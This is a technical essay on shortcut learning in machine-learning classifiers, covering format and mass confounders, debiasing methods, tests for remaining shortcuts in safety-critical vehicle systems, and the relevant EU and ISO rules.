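Detectors of AI-generated images learn to distinguish real photographs from synthetic pictures, but the two often come in different file formats. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in GenImage, a large collection. Its real photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated images are uncompressed PNG files in four fixed sizes. JPEG compression leaves small traces in the pixels, which a network can use to classify an image as real.

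When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, detectors labelled many more of them as real. To rule out the possibility that compression had erased the generator's traces, they also compressed real portraits, which have no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the portraits as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression (JPEG quality 95) and all of them after heavy compression (quality 60).

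Equalising compression and size between real and generated images raised average accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points for both network types tested. Size may explain much of the earlier failure on those images. All the generated images in GenImage are uncompressed, so the compression shortcut would have kept working on the original images from other generators. But a detector that associated 128-pixel images with "generated" would have failed on 1,024-pixel ones. Before the correction, detectors did tend to transfer better between generators with similar image sizes.

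The gain may not come entirely from matching. Grommelt and colleagues cite earlier work in which random JPEG compression during training also helped detectors recognise images from unfamiliar generators. Training on compressed generated images may make a detector rely on traces that survive compression, whether or not the real images have the same quality. A researcher could separate the two effects by compressing each class at a different quality level, so that image quality still predicts the class.

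Later work has adopted similar controls. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) warns that format differences between real and generated images may significantly alter the results of detectors trained and tested on them. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests detectors on generated images compressed to about the same quality as the real ones. It also makes generated versions of real photographs so that both classes show similar content.

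### Mass in particle physics

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and use them on measured ones. At the Large Hadron Collider, a fast-moving heavy particle such as a Higgs boson can decay into a narrow spray of lighter particles, called a jet. Classifiers known as taggers separate these jets from the far more common ones that come from ordinary quarks and gluons.

A jet's mass, calculated from the energies and directions of its particles, is a strong clue to its origin. Jets from Higgs bosons have masses near 125 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV), while the masses of ordinary jets are spread over a wide range. A network can use the mass even when it is left out of the inputs because, as *New jet tagging techniques at CMS* (2020) explains, the network can calculate it from the individual particles.

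The problem arises when physicists next look for a bump in the masses of the accepted jets. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary jets in each of three neighbouring mass ranges, and a tagger accepts 1% in the outer ranges but 3% in the middle one, around 125 GeV. It then accepts 100, 300 and 100 jets, so ordinary jets alone produce a bump that looks like a particle. *Identification of heavy, energetic, hadronically decaying particles using machine-learning techniques* (2020) reports that standard taggers significantly distort the mass distribution in this way, but that the distortion does not affect analyses that make no explicit use of that distribution.

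Physicists can weaken the link by simulating particles that do not exist. In *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026), the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's large detectors, simulated particles resembling Higgs bosons and top quarks, both with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, and ordinary jets with a broad spread of masses. This matching is only approximate, because equal ranges do not guarantee equal distributions, as the camera distances showed.

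The resulting tagger accepts more than half of the jets from Higgs bosons that decay to W bosons, and 1% of background jets. It depends less on mass than an earlier tagger trained adversarially, but the two also have different architectures. In measured collisions, the new tagger selected such Higgs jets 0.9 to 1.0 times as often as in simulation, with uncertainties of 7% to 23%.

*Invariant Representation Driven Neural Classifier for Anti-QCD Jet Tagging* (2022) matched the distributions more closely by resampling simulated jets from W bosons and top quarks until their masses had the same distribution as those of ordinary jets. Without matching, the score for "ordinary jet" depended strongly on how close a jet's mass was to that of a W boson or a top quark. The paper describes the score after matching as "perfectly mass-decorrelated", but notes that removing mass information generally makes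 a tagger less efficient. *Searching for New Physics in Hadronic Final States* (2023) also reports that mass-decorrelated taggers lose some performance.

Other methods can work better than matching. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̅ decays* (2019) compared adversarial training, matching the masses of ordinary jets to those of Higgs jets by re-weighting or removing ordinary jets, and a threshold that varies with mass. The threshold was the most robust and performed best. It leaves the training data unchanged and adjusts the score a jet needs at each mass to be accepted. A developer of a vehicle classifier could vary the threshold with distance or haze, but only with a reliable measurement of that variable for every image the deployed classifier receives. Matching in this comparison also reduced the effective amount of data, because it used existing jets instead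 of simulating new ones.

### When the link is real in use

The main objection to matching is that some links between scene and class also exist in the real world. If trucks are more common on highways, the road is useful evidence, and matching the scenes removes it. Prakash and colleagues' car detector benefited from realistically structured scenes, which supports this objection.

The usual reply is that a developer can train on matched data and then add the known frequencies back. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, describe this correction for the overall class frequencies. If a classifier has trained on equal numbers of each class and the true frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem converts its output to those frequencies. Applied separately to each type of scene, the correction is

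odds of "truck" in use = odds from the matched classifier × P(truck | scene) / P(car | scene)

An invented example can test both the objection and the reply. Suppose trucks and cars are equally common, and 80% of trucks but only 20% of cars are on highways, with the rest in towns. Seeing a highway then multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a truck by 4, and seeing a town multiplies them by ¼. Suppose also that 60% of the vehicles in each group are near the camera and 40% are far away. Shape indicates the right class for 99% of the near vehicles and 75% of the far ones.

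When a vehicle is near, its shape gives odds of 99 to 1, so the scene never changes the answer. When it is far away, its shape gives odds of only 3 to 1, so the scene determines the answer whenever the two conflict. For example, if a distant vehicle on a highway looks like a car, the odds of truck to car are ⅓ × 4 = 4/3, so the corrected classifier calls it a truck.

| Vehicles in use | Matched classifier | Matched classifier with scene frequencies added |
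|---|---|---|
| 80% of trucks and 20% of cars on highways | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| 50% of each on highways | 89.4% | 79.4% |
| 20% of trucks and 80% of cars on highways | 89.4% | 67.4% |
| Trucks in towns only | 89.4% | 59.4% |

The objection is correct, but matching lowers accuracy by only two points while the link lasts, and all of that loss comes from distant vehicles. If shape were 90% reliable at every distance, it would outweigh the scene whenever the two conflicted, and matching would not lower accuracy.

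The reply is also correct, since the added frequencies recover the two points. But they bring back the shortcut's failures. The corrected classifier makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier trained on the original link, so it misses every distant truck in a town.

Adding the frequencies explicitly still has advantages over letting a network learn them. The developer can change them for each deployment site or remove them without retraining. The scene also gets exactly the weight its frequencies justify, whereas a trained network may give too much weight to a cue that is easy to extract. Physicists similarly keep mass out of the tagger and examine it afterwards.

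The correction needs a reliable way to identify the scene, accurate frequencies for the place of use, and well-calibrated odds from the classifier. *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (Dorigo and de Castro Manzano, 2020) points out that the underlying formula is exact only for the best possible classifier. The correction also assumes that vehicles of one class in one type of scene look the same in training and in use, which is doubtful when the training images come from a renderer.

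For an emergency braking system, an average gain of two points would rarely justify a loss of thirty points on trucks in towns. A developer counting vehicles for traffic statistics might reasonably accept that trade-off.

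## What helps when the distributions cannot be matched?

Developers using measured data, or images from someone else's generator, may be unable to match the distributions. Their alternatives depend on whether they know what the nuisance variable is and whether the training data contain samples that contradict the shortcut.

If every image is labelled for haze and a few show trucks in clear air, the developer can give those few more influence in training. If none show trucks in clear air, the developer has to create some that do. If nobody suspects haze, the developer has to choose a method that assumes something about how shortcuts differ from the vehicle's own features.

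### When every group exists but some are small

Re-weighting, as described earlier, makes each truck in clear air count 19 times as much as a truck in haze. Showing the network the rare images more often has the same effect on average.

The effect of re-weighting can fade in a network large enough to fit every training image. A linear classifier trained on separable data reaches the end point described earlier, the smallest weights that give every sample a margin of at least 1, whether a truck counts once or 19 times, so re-weighting changes only how it gets there. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) notes that re-weighting usually needs sufficient regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights, to make a practical difference.

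Worst-group optimisation replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss on group g. The usual algorithm, GroupDRO, keeps an importance weight for each group. At every step it multiplies that weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the network on the weighted loss. Suppose η is 0.01 and the loss stays at 3.0 for trucks in clear air and 0.05 for trucks in haze. After 100 steps, the trucks in clear air have 19 times the weight of the others. But if the network memorises those few trucks, their training loss falls to zero and the algorithm stops favouring them.

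Last-layer retraining avoids training the whole network on so few images. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features that the earlier layers compute. The developer trains the whole network in the standard way, freezes the earlier layers, and fits a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. If the earlier layers compute both a shape feature and a haze feature, using haze will not help the new layer classify the balanced images. The method fails if the network did not learn the shape feature during standard training, which could happen if the shortcut suppresses the real rule, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model.

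Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested last-layer retraining on standard image and text benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining on a held-out set helped a great deal when that set had better group balance than the training set, but it did not improve on standard training when the balance was the same. Earlier work had found a benefit even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining was useful in itself.

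The same explanation applies to automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which needs no group labels. Apart from a correction for class size, it weights each held-out image by e^(−γp), where p is the first network's probability for the correct class. With γ = 4, a truck in clear air with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as a truck in haze with p = 0.95, so the weights roughly balance the groups. Choosing good weights is still partly guesswork. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives weights for uneven classes, but they depend on the effective number of dimensions of the features, which the paper estimates only roughly.

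Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods on the composite images of Waterbirds, whose training set has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. When they started from a pretrained ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with standard training, 78.6% with AFR, 82.2% with GroupDRO and 90.7% with last-layer retraining on balanced groups. Group labels therefore raised the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining by about 12 points.

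### Training against a nuisance predictor

Another approach penalises a classifier if its output reveals the nuisance variable. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, trained two networks together. The classifier predicts the label from the input, and an adversary tries to predict the nuisance variable from the classifier's output alone. The objective has two parts:

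E = L_f − λL_r

where L_f is the classifier's loss, L_r is the adversary's loss, and λ sets how much independence matters relative to accuracy. Training alternates between updating the adversary to lower L_r and updating the classifier to lower E. The classifier therefore improves its score by predicting the label well and by making the adversary's task harder. Louppe and colleagues proved that if the objective reaches its theoretical minimum, with λ = 1, the classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of the nuisance variable. They did not prove that the alternating updates get there.

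Often no such classifier exists, because the nuisance variable is linked to the label. On the haze data, a perfect classifier outputs "truck" for 95% of the hazy images, so the adversary can predict haze from its output with 95% accuracy and a loss of 0.20. A classifier that ignores the image gives the adversary no information, so the classifier's loss and the adversary's loss are both 0.69. The training objective, which is minimized, is −0.20λ for the perfect classifier and 0.69 − 0.69λ for the useless one, so the useless one scores better when λ is above 1.4.

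Louppe and colleagues also give a version that requires independence only within a class. A perfect classifier satisfies it, because its output is the same for trucks in haze and trucks in clear air. They tested this version on simulated particle jets, applying the penalty only to ordinary jets. The nuisance variable was the presence of about 50 overlapping collisions. With λ = 10, a measure of how clearly a search would detect a new particle rose to about 7.8, from 7 without the adversary. With λ = 500, the penalty reduced accuracy too much and the measure fell.

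No single method has replaced adversarial training. In particle physics, the newer CMS tagger described earlier instead relies on simulated particles with a wide range of masses. For images, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared adversarial training with rebalancing, which repeats images from the small groups, and with methods that split the network's features into two parts, one to predict the label and one to predict the nuisance variable. In these methods, a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two parts. The penalty can use distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent, or mutual information, which an additional network estimates.

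The table gives the AUROC on measured chest X-rays, where the nuisance variable was the patient's sex, and on measured eye scans, where it was an artificial filter. The label and the nuisance variable agreed in 95% of the training images and 5% of these test images.

| Method | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 64% | 93% |
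| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 72% | 92% |
| Distance correlation | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 85% | 97% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did much better than adversarial training. Adversarial training scored three points higher on the eye scans, but this means little because both scores varied by more than that between training runs. The adversary worked on both classes together, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Rebalancing should have removed that disadvantage, yet combining the two methods still scored 12 points below rebalancing alone on the X-rays.

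The distance-correlation penalty barely helped on the X-rays until Müller and Berens added rebalancing, probably because when the label and the nuisance variable are linked, features that accurately predict one cannot be independent of features that accurately predict the other. Mutual information did well without rebalancing, though, so this does not fully explain the result. On a third data set, of handwritten digits, no method improved much on standard training until the label and the nuisance variable agreed in more than 85% of the training images.

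For a developer with labelled groups, these results favour trying rebalancing or last-layer retraining before anything more complicated.

### When whole groups are missing

If the training data contain no trucks in clear air, re-weighting and GroupDRO cannot help, and the developer cannot build a balanced set for retraining the last layer. The within-class adversary fails too, because haze never varies among the trucks.

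A developer with a generator can render the missing images, or train on balanced synthetic data first and real data second, as described earlier. With a fixed set of images, the developer can still create missing combinations of object and background by cutting and pasting. AutoBackSwap, the method that Roder and Schweighofer propose, does this in five steps:

1. A person marks which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the object, in a few hundred training images. For Waterbirds, marking 287 images took just over four hours.
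2. A detector network learns to predict those squares and finds the object in the whole training set.
3. A program uses a strict threshold to cut out the object, so that little background comes with it. It uses a separate threshold to extract the background, so that none of the object stays behind.
4. An inpainting network fills the hole in each background.
5. During training, the program picks an object, then a random class, then a background from that class's images. It resizes, rotates and shifts the object before pasting it onto the background.

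Step 5 chooses the background without regard to the object's class, so it matches the distribution of backgrounds across classes after the fact. The finished classifier takes ordinary images and does not need the detector.

The closest competitor is a 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, which needs an outline of the object in every training image. It trains the network to recognise the object when the surroundings change and to lose confidence when the object is removed. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the training data includes landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and when it includes neither.

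| Method | All groups present | Minority groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When the minority groups were removed, last-layer retraining lost 76 points and did worse than standard training. AutoBackSwap lost less than one point and beat the next best method by 13.1 points.

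Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well, because its test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method with the minority groups present, then reused those settings without them. A developer whose data has no trucks in clear air could not tune a method that way.

Spurious Vehicles is a better test for vehicles, since a text-to-image model generated each test image as a whole. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 9.5% for standard training and 9.2% for last-layer retraining. The method of Chang, Adam and Goldenberg reached 87.5%. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% when it used detailed outlines for every training image instead of its own detector, so the coarse grid lowered accuracy by about three points. The gain was smaller on the hardest version of Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog images, where AutoBackSwap scored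 64.3% and standard training scored 51.3%.

In further tests on Waterbirds, filling the holes with the average background colour worked nearly as well as inpainting. Marking too many squares as bird did little harm, but marking too few lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because pieces of the original bird stayed in the backgrounds.

AutoBackSwap assumes that the shortcut lies outside the object. But haze also lies between the camera and the truck, so a truck cut out of a hazy image still looks hazy when pasted onto a clear road, and the network can detect the haze from the truck's own pixels. Like the penalty that Nagano and colleagues use, the method also doesn't remove shortcuts on the vehicle itself.

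### When the developer does not know the nuisance variable

If every truck in the training data is in haze and every car is in clear air, "haze means truck" fits the labels as well as any rule about shape. The data cannot show which rule the developer wants, so a method has to add an assumption. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, assumes that the examples a briefly trained network gets wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, so it cannot help if the data contains no exceptions.

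A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each class, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each class is given the image. An ordinary classifier learns the latter directly. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they add noise to it and have the model predict that noise once for each class, as if the image belonged to that class. They repeat this with different noise and choose the class with the lowest average prediction error.

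As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, an ordinary network gets little further training signal once it can classify images confidently from the haze. A generative model has to model the whole image, including the truck's shape. In a text task, Li and colleagues found that samples that fit the shortcut soon stopped contributing to the ordinary classifier's updates but kept contributing to the generative classifier's.

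On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for standard training. It also did best on four measured datasets, covering faces, tissue slides, satellite images and online comments. But Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch to keep the comparison fair. The pretrained network in Roder and Schweighofer's tests reached 74.9% with standard training, so a developer could get most of the Waterbirds gain from pretraining alone.

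The assumption is that the real feature varies less within a class than the shortcut does. Li and colleagues examined this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, on synthetic data. The real feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ. The shortcut is +B or −B and matches the class 90% of the time. This classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, the contributions to the score are therefore

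real feature, at its average value: 2/σ²

shortcut: (1.6B / 0.36B²) × B = 4.4

B cancels, so making the shortcut larger does not increase its influence, unlike in Hermann and colleagues' networks. With σ = 0.15, the real feature contributes 89 and the shortcut hardly matters. With σ = 0.6, the real feature contributes only 5.6. A classifier using only the real feature would still be right 95% of the time, but this classifier is right on only 63% of the samples that contradict the shortcut. In Li and colleagues' experiments with σ = 0.6, it did worse than an ordinary linear classifier, both on data like the training set and on data where the shortcut failed.

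A shortcut that never fails is worse still under the same formula, because its variance within each class is zero, so its weight grows without limit. A generator that gives every truck one noise level and every car another would create such a shortcut. Diffusion models may behave differently from this simple classifier, but none of the five benchmarks contains a perfect shortcut to test this. Diffusion models are also too slow for an emergency braking system, and Li and colleagues themselves say that classifying images with them takes an impractical amount of computation.

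Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, make nearly the opposite assumption, that the features most strongly correlated with the label are the shortcuts. Their method, SITAR, compresses each image into a list of numbers and encourages each number to describe a separate property. It measures the correlation v_j between each number and the label, then adds random noise to the numbers in proportion to v_j. The classifier has to predict the correct label despite the noise and keep its output stable. For small noise of strength α, the main effect is a penalty of roughly

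α² × sum over j of v_j² × (sensitivity of the output to number j)²

In the haze example, if haze and shape are each a single yes-or-no feature, haze has a correlation of 0.90 with the label and shape has a correlation of 0.80. The squares are 0.81 and 0.64, so the method penalises shape almost as much as haze. If haze appeared in only 80% of trucks and 20% of cars, its correlation would be 0.60, and the method would penalise shape more than haze. The method would penalise shape less if shape were spread over many numbers, each weakly correlated with the label.

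Pal and colleagues got their clearest result on artificially coloured digits. When colour matched the label in every training image and the test reversed the link, SITAR scored 70.3% and standard training 0%. The data suited the method's assumption because they had flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. The method also needs the compression to separate colour from shape. In a version where colour matched the label 90% of the time, if the compression left colour and shape mixed, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same level as standard training.

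When the training photographs contained no exceptions to the shortcut, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% for classifying hair colour in faces, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the background, which is spread over the image and hard to isolate. With pretrained features and the minority groups restored, SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds. On tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, it gained 1.6 points over standard training, which is less than the variation between its runs.

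Chroma-VAE, an earlier method, is designed to separate label features from nuisance features without nuisance labels. It steers the shortcut into one part of the compressed features and discards that part, which assumes the shortcut will fit there. In Pal and colleagues' comparison, it scored 54.4% on the worst group of faces but only 11.2% on Waterbirds, below standard training.

They also found that most of its protection disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with a linear classifier or a small network. The features it keeps still contain the shortcut on a smaller scale. If haze changes one of these features by 0.01 while shape changes others by 1, haze hardly affects which images are nearest to each other, but a linear classifier can recover the shortcut by giving that feature a weight 100 times as large.

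## How are remaining shortcuts tested for in a safety-critical system?

An ordinary test set from the same generator will not reveal a shortcut that survives these repairs, so a developer needs tests that measure the link between the nuisance variable and the label directly or break it on purpose. The test that takes the least effort is done before training.

### Predicting the label from the log

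The developer trains a small classifier, such as a random forest, to predict the label from the logged generator parameters alone, then tests it on held-out scenes. The inputs should include the software version, rendering date, 3D model supplier and file size, as well as obvious settings such as sun height. They should exclude parameters that describe the vehicle itself, such as its length.

Any score reliably above chance indicates a leak. With 2,000 held-out scenes, half of trucks and half of cars, guessing scores above 51.8% only about one time in twenty. A score of 55% therefore indicates a leak, but 51% is inconclusive. If haze appeared in 51% of trucks and 49% of cars, the best possible score would be 51%, and this test would usually miss the leak. When one class is much more common, the developer should use balanced accuracy or AUROC, because always guessing the common class gives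 a high plain accuracy.

A network will not necessarily use a leaked parameter, which may not be visible in the image. But fixing the generator is usually easier than finding out whether the network uses it. The audit also misses anything the log does not record, including the noise and scaling effects described earlier, so the developer should repeat it with measurements of the finished images.

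### Hiding the vehicle or its surroundings

The next tests are the background-only, object-only and mask-position controls that Shaya used on measured radar images. Shaya trained a separate copy of the network for each control, with a mask of the same size for every class. Shaya also set each image's contrast from the unmasked pixels alone, because a bright vehicle could otherwise have darkened the background before it was masked, leaving information about the vehicle in the background.

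Passing the test requires the background-only network to score at chance on held-out scenes and the object-only network to do about as well as one trained on full images. If the background-only score is above chance, the mask-position score shows how much of the excess could come from the vehicle's position in the frame. The radar networks described earlier failed by a wide margin.

A developer with a renderer can also produce each scene without the vehicle, its shadow or its reflections. Both versions are worth running, because the empty scene also lacks any change in exposure or scaling that the vehicle would have caused.

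As in the radar experiments, the deployed network may use less of the background than these controls suggest. Like background swapping, the controls miss shortcuts on the vehicle itself or in haze in front of it.

### Shuffling backgrounds among classes

To test the deployed network, the developer can put trucks on backgrounds that accompanied cars in training, and vice versa. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) ran this kind of test with handwritten digits composited onto photographs. Each digit had its own set of backgrounds in training. With four per digit, a small convolutional network scored 37.5% when Hidayat shuffled the backgrounds among digits and 45.7% on backgrounds it had never seen.

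The shuffled test is easier to interpret than a test on unfamiliar backgrounds, which can lower accuracy just because the network has never seen them. The shuffled test uses only backgrounds the network has already seen.

Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of answers that match the background's class. With eight backgrounds per digit, the network scored 71.3% and had a follow rate of 26.9%. Averaging the outputs of eight such networks gave 88.4% and 16.3%. These add up to more than 100%, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds in the shuffle. A developer should leave those images out of the count, because following the background gives the right answer for them.

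A network passes if it is equally accurate on original and shuffled backgrounds and if, when it is wrong, it predicts the background's class no more often than any other wrong class. The follow rate, which is how often the network wrongly predicts the background's class, gives no extra information when there are only two classes, because it then equals the error rate. It also does not detect networks that use the background in some other way, as Hidayat acknowledges.

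The test has to use the network that the developer will deploy, because scores can differ widely between networks. With eight backgrounds per digit, two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%, far below the small network.

### Changing one setting at a time

The developer can then re-render each vehicle with one nuisance parameter changed and count how often the classifier's output changes. Some vehicles should also be re-rendered with only the random noise changed, to give a baseline count. The classifier passes if its count is no higher than the baseline and below a limit the developer set in advance.

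Adding haze to an image can change the classifier's output either because the classifier uses haze as a shortcut or because the haze hides the vehicle. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish these causes. If adding haze changes the output from "car" to "truck" for 60 of 1,000 car images, but from "truck" to "car" for only 5 of 1,000 truck images, the classifier is probably using haze as evidence for "truck". If it changes 30 of each, the haze is more likely to be making all vehicles harder to recognise.

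*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar measure, the spurious score. It uses images that lack a cue and that the network does not assign to the class linked with that cue. The score is the share of these images that the network assigns to that class once the cue is added. In the paper's experiments, a network counted as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. That limit would be far too loose for a braking system, since adding haze could make the network misclassify almost one car in ten as a truck.

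Changing one parameter at a time can miss shortcuts that push the classifier toward the same answer. Suppose haze and a highway each add 2.9 to the log-odds of "truck", clear air and a town each subtract 2.9, and a truck's shape adds 2.2. For a truck on a hazy highway, the total is 8.0. If the developer clears the haze, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the answer is still "truck". If the developer also moves the truck into a town, the total falls to −3.6 and the answer becomes "car". Some test pairs should therefore change several parameters together.

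### What 3,000 unchanged pairs establish

If the true rate of changed outputs is p, the probability of seeing no changes in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Changed outputs | Independent pairs | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
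| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |

If none of 3,000 pairs shows a change, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of change is below about 0.1%. But if the pairs show only 100 scenes from 30 directions each, they may provide little more information than 100 independent pairs, and the upper limit could be close to 3%.

The limit also applies to the average over all the pairs. If only 150 of them show trucks in narrow streets, the limit for that group is 2%. If the developer tests ten parameters with 3,000 pairs each and wants 95% confidence in all ten limits at once, each limit rises to about 0.18%.

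Testing more pairs cannot extend the result beyond the conditions the generator covers. If the generator never produces snow, the test provides no evidence about snow, and if its haze looks unlike real haze, the limit applies only to simulated haze.

### Accuracy by group and in new recording sessions

The developer should also calculate accuracy for every group, including combinations that the generator's usual rules would reject. The least accurate group has to meet the requirement with a margin for chance. If a classifier recognises 90 of 100 trucks in narrow streets, the 95% lower limit on its true accuracy is only about 84%. When there are many parameters, the developer can't test every combination, and a shortcut can remain in an untested group. Two groups can also have equal accuracy even if the nuisance variable changes individual answers, because wrong answers that become right can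 offset right answers that become wrong, as explained earlier.

None of these tests can show whether the simulated images resemble real ones. That requires measured data from separate sessions, recorded on different days, in different places and with different individual vehicles. Every class should appear in every session so that the classifier can't use the session to identify the class. No session should contribute to both training and testing, since random splits hid shortcuts in the drone and bearing data. To pass, the classifier must meet the accuracy requirement in each new session, not just on average.

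The number of sessions limits what this test can prove. Ten thousand frames from three mornings are weak evidence of how the classifier will perform on a fourth. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that there is a shortcut, because inaccurate 3D models would lower it too. Repeating the test with the background hidden can help separate these causes. If accuracy rises, as it did for Shaya's networks in new scenes, the background was causing errors.

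### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

Saliency maps appear to offer a way to test for shortcuts without new data. Adebayo and colleagues tested how well they work by training networks on real hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with a synthetic cue added to one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it for networks that did not rely on it too. They did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew to look for it. Haze would probably be at least as hard to find, because it covers the whole image, including the vehicle.

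Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever of the three kinds of explanation they were given. Among those who were warned, the only group that clearly rejected them had a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names. Saliency maps did not help enough, even with the warning.

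*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. However, a saliency map shows where the network is sensitive, not what would happen if that part of the image changed. It is best used to suggest which parameter to change in the paired test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the training data of systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to examine their data for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant and sufficiently representative, have "the appropriate statistical properties", and take account of the setting in which the system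 will operate.

The article does not mention synthetic data or links between recording conditions and labels. A shortcut that makes a classifier miss trucks in towns could reasonably count as a bias that affects safety, but the article does not name a test for such a shortcut.

The demand for representative data could also seem to conflict with matching. If most trucks in use are on highways, a training set with half of its trucks in towns does not represent their real frequencies. However, the article allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirements together, so a developer could argue for training on matched data and also testing on data with realistic frequencies.

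Article 10 does not apply directly to every system discussed here. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes and leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft mostly to the laws for those sectors. For other products, a system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that a safety component must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience or to assist the user do not qualify.

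The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay first among the changes that companies should prioritise. The requirements were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were prepared late.

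### Standards for vehicles and the AMLAS method

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. A classifier that relies on a shortcut fits ISO 21448, since no part of it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing guidance on machine learning.

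Standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. But Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. They filled in these details with AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. It has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and produces 34 pieces of evidence. One stage covers the data, which the developer divides into development, internal test and verification sets. The verification set must not influence training.

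### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. All the images are synthetic, and the developers published the data, the code and the whole safety case.

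The data had to meet 20 requirements, grouped under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, it had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle. The balance requirements covered gender, age and the presence of both positive and negative examples. None of the 20 required pedestrians and other objects to have the same distribution of distances, speeds or directions.

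The pedestrians and the other objects did not have the same distribution of scenarios. The scripts moved each of eight pedestrian models through 616 scenarios, at four speeds, either across the road at seven angles or along it in both directions. The sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder had only 20 scenarios each, and always crossed at a right angle at 4 metres per second.

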